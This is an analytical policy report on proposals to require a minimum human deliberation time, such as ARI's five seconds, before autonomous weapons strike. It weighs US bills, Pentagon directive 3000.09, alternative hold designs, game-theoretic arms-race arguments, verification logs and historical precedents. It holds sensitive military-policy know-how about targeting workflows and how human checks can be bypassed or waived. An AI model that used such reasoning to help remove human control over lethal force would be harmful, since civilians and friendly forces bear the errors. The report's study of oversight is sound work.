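ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea. Software reports with 94 per cent confidence that a fast attack boat is closing on the carrier group. She has time to read the figure and authorise the strike, but not to ask whether the radio signal came from that boat or whether the software's training data included this type of hull.

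Five seconds would help her only if she could answer those questions from her console. She might notice a mismatch if the console showed the source of the signal next to the boat's position, but telephoning an analyst would take minutes.

The plan would also require commanders to justify letting a weapon fire without the wait. They would have to claim a waiver, so nobody could remove the human by default. But ARI does not specify how long a waiver would last. If one could cover a whole campaign, the law might have little effect in a major war.

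### Levels of control

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons. He asks for more than ARI does but doesn't give a number. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* divides human control into five levels.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies the target, deliberates and starts the attack | Ideal |
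| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person approves it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks the target alone | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings in which operators used an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. At this level, they were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure and reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians when there is doubt, because the weapon attacks unless somebody objects.

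ARI's five-second minimum would put human control at level 3 on Sharkey's scale if the operator has to approve the attack, or level 4 if the operator can only stop it. Sharkey would not accept either level.

His conditions are demanding. He requires "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when the attack starts, the ability to react to changes, and a way to abort quickly. A bomber crew dropping satellite-guided bombs at night does not meet these conditions, nor does an artillery crew firing at coordinates, even if no software chose the target. "Sufficient time for deliberation" is also hard to enforce, because an engineer can test whether a weapon waits five seconds, but lawyers might never agree on whether a given time was sufficient.

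### What official texts require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no minimum deliberation time. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review of most autonomous weapons by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks (many weapons arriving together) are exempt from this review, but must still meet the requirement for human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

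Several U.S. senators proposed laws in June 2026. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. It would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it "when appropriate given system design". That wording is weak because a manufacturer could design a weapon too fast for anyone to stop and then argue that supervision was not appropriate to the design. The bill sets no minimum deliberation time, and it protects interceptors as long as human supervision remains part of how they work.

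Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate four days later. The bill sets no minimum deliberation time either, but it comes closer to addressing the problem. Tests of a weapon "may include" checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, though this check is optional. The bill also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a set period, which limits how long the weapon can keep attacking but does not give the operator more time to think.

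Schiff's bill also has a narrower exemption for urgent defence than ARI's plan. It applies only when there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. This would cover a gun that destroys incoming rockets, but not one that fires at a crewed aircraft. The text appears to exempt "unmanned aircraft systems" themselves, though it probably means defences against them. A separate clause would require advance review of a defensive system if it covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure.

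The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to become law. Liang reports that the Senate committee's version combines a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with large parts of Kelly's. The requirements he lists include supervision, a way to stop the weapon, manual control and records of how it selected targets, but no minimum deliberation time. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive.

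The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that in late November committee leaders were still working on a compromise. In early December, party leaders were reportedly considering attaching it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027.

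By then, ARI itself had asked for something less specific. In a 3 June letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) and two other groups asked that an operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The letter does not mention five seconds. The groups may have thought general wording would win more votes, but it would leave the Pentagon to decide how much time is enough.

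States have discussed human control since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft text under negotiation in 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context, and for limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. It did not set a minimum time for a decision.

### Does the evidence support five seconds?

ARI bases its five-second minimum on research on drivers. It interprets this research as showing that people need about three seconds to gain minimal awareness of a situation and keep improving until about seven. In the driving study described earlier, some judgments kept improving well after that. Five seconds would therefore interrupt an operator who was still working out what was on the screen. ARI accepts that this is not the best possible time. But the drivers only had to report what they had seen, and checking whether a machine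 has chosen the wrong target could take much longer.

ARI takes its upper limit of ten seconds from the experiment with outdated maps described earlier, but that experiment tested old information, not waiting.

ARI argues that a short wait would be nothing new because American systems already work with delays from slow networks and buffered data. But a hold would add to those delays. If the picture is already 8 seconds old and does not refresh during a five-second hold, the operator will fire on information that is 13 seconds old.

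ARI's main historical case is the Tornado. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds, but the crew had about a minute, so a five-second minimum would have changed nothing. ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot absorb a recommendation and override it. If so, a five-second minimum is too short by ARI's own standard.

A five-second minimum is more a political compromise than a research finding. It would rule out instant approval, and it is short enough that many commanders might accept it.

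### When the operator does not answer

The plan's most serious gap is that ARI does not specify what the weapon does if five seconds pass without an answer. If it holds fire, the operator can think for as long as the target remains available, and the law only prevents him from approving too soon. If it fires, the five-second minimum becomes his deadline to object, unless the designer gives him more time.

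Suppose software recommends attacks on 20 vehicles at once, and the operator needs five seconds to review each. If the attacks go ahead unless he objects before a countdown ends, and all 20 countdowns end when he has reviewed only one vehicle, the other 19 attacks go ahead without review. A system that requires his approval would hold each attack until he gives it.

ARI probably intends the weapon to hold fire if the operator does not respond. It describes human approval as the normal case, and in its June letter it asks for an operator to make the decision. But the plan's wording is a "minimum human decision window before autonomous lethal engagement". Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that needs approval does not meet that definition, so a lawyer could read the plan as requiring only five seconds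 in which to veto an attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. A statute should state explicitly what the weapon must do if the operator does not respond.

If an operator does not respond to a recommendation to attack a vehicle, boat or person, it is better to hold fire, because an attacker cannot undo a wrong strike and often gets another chance at a vehicle. If a missile is about to hit a crewed ship, it makes more sense to fire, because the operator may be overwhelmed or injured. With 30 seconds to spare, the software could first pass the recommendation to another operator.

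### What the exemptions leave

ARI's clearest exemptions are for systems that shoot at projectiles in flight. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy anti-tank rockets within milliseconds, so no person could approve each shot. Guns that intercept mortar rounds and rockets have only seconds to fire. ARI would also exempt "other inbound intercepts". The five-second wait would apply to decisions about people and platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft.

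| Engagement | Would the wait apply? | Would it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile closing on a ship | No | No |
| An attack drone that a base detects 12 kilometres away | Unclear, since it is both an aircraft and an incoming weapon | Very little, because the crew has over three minutes |
| A crewed aircraft that the crew or computer takes for a missile | Probably not | It might, if the crew used the time to check |
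| A launcher or house that staff have reviewed | Yes | No, because even a 20-second review is longer |
| A vehicle that a drone finds and attacks by itself | Yes | Yes |

The wait would therefore matter most for weapons that find targets on the ground or at sea and attack them immediately, and for consoles where an operator can approve a target with one click. These systems account for a small share of today's strikes, but that share could grow quickly. ARI wants the rule in place before the Pentagon buys many such weapons, because changing them afterwards would be harder.

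The exemption for incoming missiles has a more serious weakness, because it depends on correctly identifying the target. Crews or their computers misidentified the Tornado, flight 752 and the two Navy jets the Gettysburg fired on as missiles, so the exemption would have removed the wait in each case. Schiff's bill has a similar problem, since nobody who believes the target is a missile foresees a death.

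Congress could base the exemption on measured speed instead. An exemption only for tracks faster than 750 metres a second would cover hardly any aircraft. The wait would apply to slower tracks, including subsonic cruise missiles, which fly at about 300 metres a second. A ship that detected such a missile 30 kilometres away would have time to wait five seconds, but one that detected it at 2 kilometres would not. The wait could therefore end automatically once a track came within a set distance. Under this rule, the Gettysburg's crew would have had to wait while the jets were farther out but could still have fired in an emergency.

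### When no operator can be reached

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot send a recommendation to anyone. Waiting five seconds would only give the target time to move, and a lorry travelling at 15 metres a second would cover 75 metres. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also especially dangerous because nobody can recall the weapon. Its plan has no separate rule for this situation, so a commander would presumably need a waiver before launch.

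Schiff's bill deals with the problem more directly. Under it, an uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. If an operator had selected six of ten launchers before jamming cut the link, the drone could still attack those six, but not the other four until the link returned.

That is a military disadvantage, and it gives the enemy a reason to jam. The rule still seems right for weapons searching among civilian vehicles, where nobody could correct a mistake. Commanders might reasonably want an exception on the open sea or over a known missile base. The weapon also has to enforce the rule itself, which the equipment that shot down flight 752 did not do.

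### Other ways to build in a delay

A uniform hold applies the same delay to obvious and doubtful targets. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. Holding each one for five seconds takes 500 seconds of an operator's attention. If the system flags 20 recommendations as doubtful, the operator can spend the same 500 seconds on those alone, at 25 seconds each. If seven of the ten errors are among them, each of the seven gets five times as much attention.

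The result depends on what triggers the hold. If the flags are no better than chance, only two of the ten errors will be among the 20 flagged cases, and the uniform hold may work better. The software's confidence is a poor trigger because the most dangerous errors are often confident ones, as with the 94 per cent boat. Better triggers are facts that the software does not have to judge, such as a broken transponder reader, a nearby air route, an image more than 90 days old, or a house within the weapon's reach.

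A second approving officer can catch errors that the first misses. If one officer catches half of the ten errors and another independently catches half of the rest, between two and three wrong strikes remain instead of five. But each officer will also reject some valid targets. If each rejects 5 per cent of the 90 valid ones, requiring both to agree raises the number lost from about four to about nine. The second officer also needs different information, because two people looking at the same outdated label will probably both accept it.

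A required question makes the operator use the deliberation time. Before firing at an aircraft, he might have to enter whether it is climbing or descending. The system could compare his answer with its own data and block the launch if they conflict. Aboard the Vincennes, this might have exposed within a few seconds the false reports of a descent. The main danger is that an operator who answers the same question a hundred times a night may stop looking at the display before he answers, so the question should concern something that varies and that he has to read there.

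A cap on approvals limits how far a commander can shorten reviews. An officer who may approve no more than 30 targets an hour has an average of two minutes for each, but he could still approve all 30 in the first ten minutes, at 20 seconds each. A cap is also unsuitable for a drone raid, in which twenty targets may arrive within a minute. Mobile launchers above the cap may leave before anyone can consider them. If launchers stay for 30 minutes on average, only about 14 per cent will still be there after an hour in the queue. For fixed targets, a cap mainly delays strikes or requires more reviewers. Adding trained reviewers serves the cap's purpose, even if a commander does so to get around it.

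| Design | Cost | Best use | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform hold | A few seconds on every target | Preventing instant approval | The operator just waits |
| Hold triggered by risk or doubt | A longer wait on a few targets | Large numbers of mostly clear targets | A confident error triggers nothing |
| Second approver | More staff and more valid targets rejected | Strikes near civilians | Both people rely on the same wrong data |
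| Required question | A few seconds and some attention | Mistakes that the sensors can expose | The answer becomes a habit |
| Cap on approvals | A queue, or more reviewers | Fixed targets | The officer rushes and then sits idle |

These designs work better together. For a track near a civil air route, the operator could be required to answer a question about its altitude while a second person checks the flight schedule. If both finished within 15 seconds, they would probably catch more errors than an operator who waited 15 seconds in front of an approve button. No experiment on weapons crews has shown how large the difference would be. The study of people choosing meal ingredients, however, suggests that requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice can reduce blind acceptance.

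### Waiting and deliberating

The obvious objection to any minimum hold is that making operators wait does not ensure that they think. ARI accepts this, calling time "a necessary but insufficient condition", and also asks for training, better displays and commanders who expect operators to question the machine.

Sharkey gives a psychological reason for the objection. He distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning, and argues that the fast kind suppresses doubt, invents intentions and ignores missing evidence. For example, an observer may mistake rakes being loaded onto a lorry for rifles, or take a man firing a gun for an enemy until they look to the side and see the wolf he is shooting at. Slow reasoning takes attention and memory, and stress easily disrupts it.

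The division is a simplification, since a trained operator's quick judgment can be excellent. But Sharkey's examples show why time alone is often not enough. The observer has to look for the wolf, and he may not, however long he has, as the Kabul strike showed.

A minimum hold can still help if the operator's mind wanders. It gives somebody else time to point out a mistake, and it gives the computer time to reclassify a changing track. It also stops a manufacturer from selling a weapon with a human approval step that no human could perform. These benefits are modest, but a five-second delay does almost no harm when the strike can wait.

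A better rule would base the minimum on tests of each weapon. Testers could mix 50 false targets into an exercise and vary the time operators have to review each target. Suppose the operators catch 15 of the false targets with five seconds, 30 with 15 seconds, 40 with 30 seconds and 41 with a minute. A 30-second minimum would be sensible for targets that can wait that long, because another 30 seconds would help operators catch only one more. Congress could require this by changing "may include" to "shall include" in Schiff's bill and requiring the Pentagon to base each minimum on the results.

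If the weapon has to fire within five seconds, its operators would miss 35 of the 50 false targets in the same test. The Pentagon could still use it, for example against missiles at sea. But it would have to justify it as a weapon that mostly makes its own decisions, and could not cite the operator's approval as the safeguard.

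## Whether one side can keep its delays when its adversary automates

Congress can impose delays only on American forces. If the side that shoots first usually wins, a force that delays when its enemy doesn't is at a disadvantage, and it will either drop the delay or keep losing.

### The argument from competition

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect sensors, autonomous weapons and networks to speed up the kill chain until the people in it become bottlenecks. Approvals would then come after the situation had changed, and every later decision would start from older information. Under that pressure, they predict, people will approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more by itself. The force would still lose time to human approval steps,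 even though people no longer controlled the decisions. They conclude that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions. He added that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

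In a January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, Pete Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He was writing about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, not how quickly crews fire. Retired commanders have since tried to limit AI's role. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say*, David Deptula distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling the kill chain". Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, said in the same article that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace the human.

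Hill and Gerras offer little evidence that an enemy would force a faster pace. Their title comes from a television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind and start hiding them in their clothes. Their own supervisor has the belt sped up. The essay's military example is Lavender, the Israeli database, where the pressure also came from above. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini's *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time, such as the half-hour flight of a nuclear missile, from one that commanders induce, and puts the reported Israeli practice in the second category. One anonymous source said that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If those accounts are right, officers were coping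 badly with a tempo that their own headquarters had chosen and could have slowed.

### A game with two players

Suppose two equal forces each choose whether to keep a delay or drop it, and score the outcome as zero if both keep it. Four quantities determine the other scores:

- *g*, the gain from being the only fast side
- *l*, the loss from being the only slow side
- *e*, the harm a force does through hasty mistakes that the delay would have prevented, such as killing civilians or its own pilots
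- *m*, the extra harm to each side when both are fast, mainly from fighting that neither intended

A force that drops the delay alone scores *g* − *e*, and its enemy scores −*l*. If both drop it, their advantages cancel and each scores −(*e* + *m*). A force does better by dropping the delay against an enemy that keeps it if *g* is greater than *e*, and against one that drops it if *l* is greater than *e* + *m*. The table uses invented values, with *e* = 2 and *m* = 1 throughout.

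| Game | *g* | *l* | Both keep | Only you drop | Only you keep | Both drop | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −6 | −3 | Drop, whatever the enemy does |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −3 | Do what the enemy does |
| Cheap delay | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Keep, whatever the enemy does |

The prisoner's dilemma is the strongest form of the argument from competition. Each side does better by dropping its delay whatever the other does, but when both drop it, each gets a payoff of −3 instead of the 0 they would get if both kept it.

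In the stag hunt, each side prefers to keep its delay as long as the other does. Each needs assurance, though, because a side loses so much if it alone is slow. With these values, keeping the delay is the better choice only if the enemy is more than 75 per cent likely to keep its own. If better radar or faster interceptors cut *l* from 6 to 4, a likelihood above 50 per cent is enough. If *l* is below 3, keeping the delay is the better choice whatever the enemy does.

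### Which game fits which setting

Missile defence does not fit any of these games well. A missile flies at the same speed whether a person or a computer launched it, so the enemy's delays do not change how long the defender has to decide. A hold that lasts longer than that is a mistake even if the enemy deliberates for hours before launching. Two navies that both waited would not be better off, since each would lose ships.

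A base that detects a slow drone early loses little by delaying its response. Automation matters here mainly because it helps the enemy send many drones at once. The operator then has less time for each drone, and *l* rises until it no longer makes sense to approve engagements one by one. This rise has little to do with how quickly the enemy makes decisions.

Whether a side can keep its delays varies more for strikes on fleeting targets. How long a launcher stays in place depends on its crew's drill and its fuel, not on whether its side's targeting software waits for approval. If the launcher can't hit the force hunting it, a five-second hold loses few targets, while a ten-minute review may lose many. Two forces face the prisoner's dilemma when they hunt each other, as rival artillery units do.

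Suppose two batteries detect each other at the same moment. Each needs between 5 and 15 minutes to fire, with every time in that range equally likely, so each has an even chance of firing first. If one adds a five-second hold, its chance falls to 49.2 per cent. A one-minute review lowers it to 40.5 per cent and a five-minute review to 12.5 per cent. Now suppose that automation cuts both batteries' firing times to between 5 and 15 seconds. The five-second hold then lowers the chance to 12.5 per cent.

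A hold that does almost no harm today could therefore become disastrous if the rest of the kill chain gets short enough. It is uncertain how soon that might happen. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the tempo of war to push at the limits of what people can do. In 2026, even jets already circling over Iran needed minutes to reach a launcher. American forces also struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that Task & Purpose confirmed. Their commanders say that people made the final decisions, but the strike rate doesn't measure how carefully they made them.

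### Escalation at machine speed

A force that is fast in battle may start one it did not want. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous drones operating close together during a crisis. Each side's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and it might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket's flame and strike back.

Altmann and Sauer compare this danger with trading software. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, computerised trading helped to cause a plunge in American share prices, which automatic circuit breakers halted. Nobody has the authority to suspend a war like this. The comparison is loose, because armies test their weapons far more thoroughly than booksellers test a pricing program, but an army can't test its software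 against the enemy's before they fight. Altmann and Sauer limit the danger to wars in which both sides have such weapons.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extends this danger to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may let subordinates launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or decide to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. He also gives the opposing case, that armed forces want weapons that work, leaders want to control escalation themselves, and faster detection might give leaders more time to decide. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles the matter. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he noted that a country fighting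 at machine speed can also lose faster, a point that advocates of speed tend to leave out.

In the game, escalation raises *m*. If *m* rises above 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, a force does better to stay slow against a fast enemy than to speed up too. But it would still gain from being the only fast side, so fear of escalation is not by itself enough reason to wait while the enemy waits. It is a much better argument for an agreement than for unilateral restraint.

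### Mistakes and decoys

A force's own mistakes are a stronger reason to keep its delays even if its enemy does not, because *e*, the term for those mistakes, makes speed less attractive whatever the enemy does. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising *e* from 2 to 6 makes keeping the delay the better choice against both a slow enemy and a fast one.

Some of that harm is military. A force that shoots down its allies' aircraft may lose their help, and one that kills civilians may face more attacks, as the research on Afghanistan suggests. Haste can also make a force slower later. Patriot crews lost the right to fire without permission after Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

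This argument works only if operators use the delay to catch mistakes. Hill and Gerras are most persuasive on this point, and improving reviews would address their objection better than lengthening them.

An enemy can also exploit a weapon that fires by itself. Suppose a battery has 40 interceptors, and the enemy sends 40 cheap decoys ahead of ten missiles. If the battery fires once at everything, it has no interceptors left for the missiles. If the crew takes five seconds to look and recognises half of the decoys, 20 interceptors remain. The pause saves interceptors only when the crew can tell some decoys from missiles, so the enemy has to build more convincing decoys to defeat it.

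### What other forces say and what they field

China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. In a chapter on military robots, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues describe China's criteria for the ban as technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would not have been banned. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover conventional weapons.

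Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized warfare". Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* says they care less about autonomous weapons than about using AI to combine data and speed up command, so that China can act before an opponent has organised a response. This resembles the Pentagon's use of Maven and doesn't establish that Chinese crews fire without approval. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no recent wartime practice to compare with the doctrine.

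Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough. In Ukraine it mostly uses drones that a pilot steers or that fly to preset coordinates, though Ukrainian military intelligence says one Russian drone, the V2U, can search for targets by itself. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, an older Soviet system called Perimeter would pass the authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

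Ukraine has openly pursued more autonomy for its drones. Most commonly, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone for the last stretch, because Russian jamming tends to cut the radio link there. The automation addresses lost communication, not slow decisions. A deliberate delay before the pilot commits the drone would do Ukraine little harm unless the target was about to move.

Israel has the widest reported gap between rule and practice, if the anonymous officers who described 20-second checks were right. But its enemy, Hamas, had nothing like Israel's automation, so competition with an automated adversary does not explain the haste.

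Coffman may still be right about where these countries are heading, but the article that quotes him names no weapon in service. His example was a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement, and landmines have done much the same for generations. Another retired officer in the article nearly made this point.

Exaggerated claims can themselves be dangerous. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that no AI arms race was under way, but that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. In the stag hunt, too, a change in belief can be enough to change behaviour. If a government's estimate of the chance that its enemy will wait falls from 80 per cent to 70, its best choice changes from keeping the delay to dropping it, even though the enemy has done nothing. Watson likewise warns that restraint can seem irrational to leaders who believe that delay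 may be fatal.

### Checking that a hold is switched on

Forces that expect to meet again can both keep their delays even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other for cheating. With the values in the table, if cheating leads both sides to drop the delay for good, mutual restraint is stable when the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent. This works only if each side notices when the other cheats, so an agreement to keep delays would help most if each could see the other keeping them.

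A hold is very hard to inspect. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may amount to a checkbox on a screen, that no state would let others inspect its weapons' software, and that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. A minimum hold would be just as easy to change, and a weapon set to wait five seconds looks the same from outside as one set not to wait.

They suggest checking afterwards, using a "glass box" on each weapon that records the data passing between the machine and its operator. The state would keep the record but lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of it, with the time of the launch order, so that any later change to the record could be detected. If someone suspected a violation, the state would hand the record to an international monitor. The same device could record the time between a recommendation and an engagement. But it would not reveal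 beforehand that a force planned to switch off its holds, and a government at war would have little reason to cooperate.

Horowitz's proposal is more modest. States would agree to share information about where they deploy autonomous systems, on the model of the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. This could help a government recognise an accident before responding to it as an attack, though it would not prove that any state keeps its delays.

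A force that keeps a delay for its own benefit has to verify only its own crews' compliance, not the enemy's. A parliament or inspector general can check this by reading the force's logs. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded operators to change settings without permission, including the time allowed for a decision. Logs would reveal such changes, and a lock that needs a second person's key would make them more difficult.

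Superiors could also remove the hold. Hegseth's memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board deals with obstacles to fielding AI, and nobody has announced that it would change rules on engagement. But if a minimum hold existed only in Pentagon policy and someone presented it as an obstacle to fielding AI, the board could apparently waive it. Removing a hold set by law would require Congress to act, unless Congress had already allowed for a waiver.

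### Restraint that lasted and restraint that collapsed

Submarine warfare is the closest precedent because its rules required a delay. A submarine had to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. In the First World War, Britain armed merchant ships and disguised some warships as merchants, so a submarine that surfaced and waited might not survive. Germany limited its attacks after killing American passengers, but it abandoned the restrictions on 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war two months later.

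The main naval powers reaffirmed the rule in 1936. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, abandoning a delay that exposed its submarine crews. But Germany's decision to abandon the same delay in 1917 had helped bring the United States into the war against it, which is the kind of harm that *e* represents.

The bans on landmines and blinding lasers offer evidence about whether restraint lasts, although they cover weapons rather than delays. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers seems to have held. Armies give up little by following it, since they can still use lasers for other purposes.

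Delays have lasted where the force could tolerate them. During the Cold War both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and people checked them before acting. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported an apparent American launch as a malfunction. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and each side expected some of its weapons to survive a first strike, so waiting did not mean defeat. According to Hawley, the Air Force's control over Patriot shots lasted at least 14 years, though American batteries seldom had to stop missiles in that time.

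These few cases fit the game reasonably well. Restraint collapsed or weakened when those who practiced it believed it endangered them, and it lasted when they had time or protection to spare. A government that wants to keep a delay in war should therefore pay for sensors, shelters and interceptors as well as write rules.

### Peacetime, limited war and saturation

A force can use different settings in different situations. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that human authority should move between "in the loop", "on the loop" and looser forms as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. She gives no thresholds, but the harm caused by delay suggests some.

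| Target | Peacetime | Limited war | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile closing on a ship | No fixed hold | No fixed hold | No fixed hold |
| Slow drone | Hold and identify | Hold that ends at a set distance | One decision for the raid, with a closer look at odd tracks |
| Aircraft that may have a crew | Hold, with a radio or visual check | Hold that ends at a set distance | The same, as long as there is time |
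| House or vehicle on the ground | Full review | Full review | Full review, except for launchers about to fire |

In peacetime, hostile tracks are rare and one wrong shot can start a war, so a force should keep its delays even if its rivals have none. Its ships must still be ready to fire, which the USS Stark was not. In a limited war, such as the American campaign against the Houthis, attacks come more often, but ships may have hours between them, and friendly aircraft that could be shot down by mistake fly every day. The force can still keep most of its delays.

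The competition argument is right about saturation, but only for intercepting weapons already on their way. During a missile raid, a headquarters has no reason to shorten its review of a strike on a house in another city, because the house will still be there afterward. But commanders may be tempted to speed up everything at once.

Relaxing the holds also needs safeguards. If software relaxes them whenever 20 tracks approach together, an enemy can send 20 cheap decoys and hope that the defenders shoot down an airliner or their own jets. A commander could confirm the change when there is time, and it could lapse after 15 minutes unless renewed. The trigger should be detected weapons rather than an expected attack. The crew that shot down flight 752 was waiting for an American counterstrike that never came. A rule that dropped holds whenever commanders expected a large attack would have allowed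 that crew to fire, but a rule that required many tracks approaching together would not.
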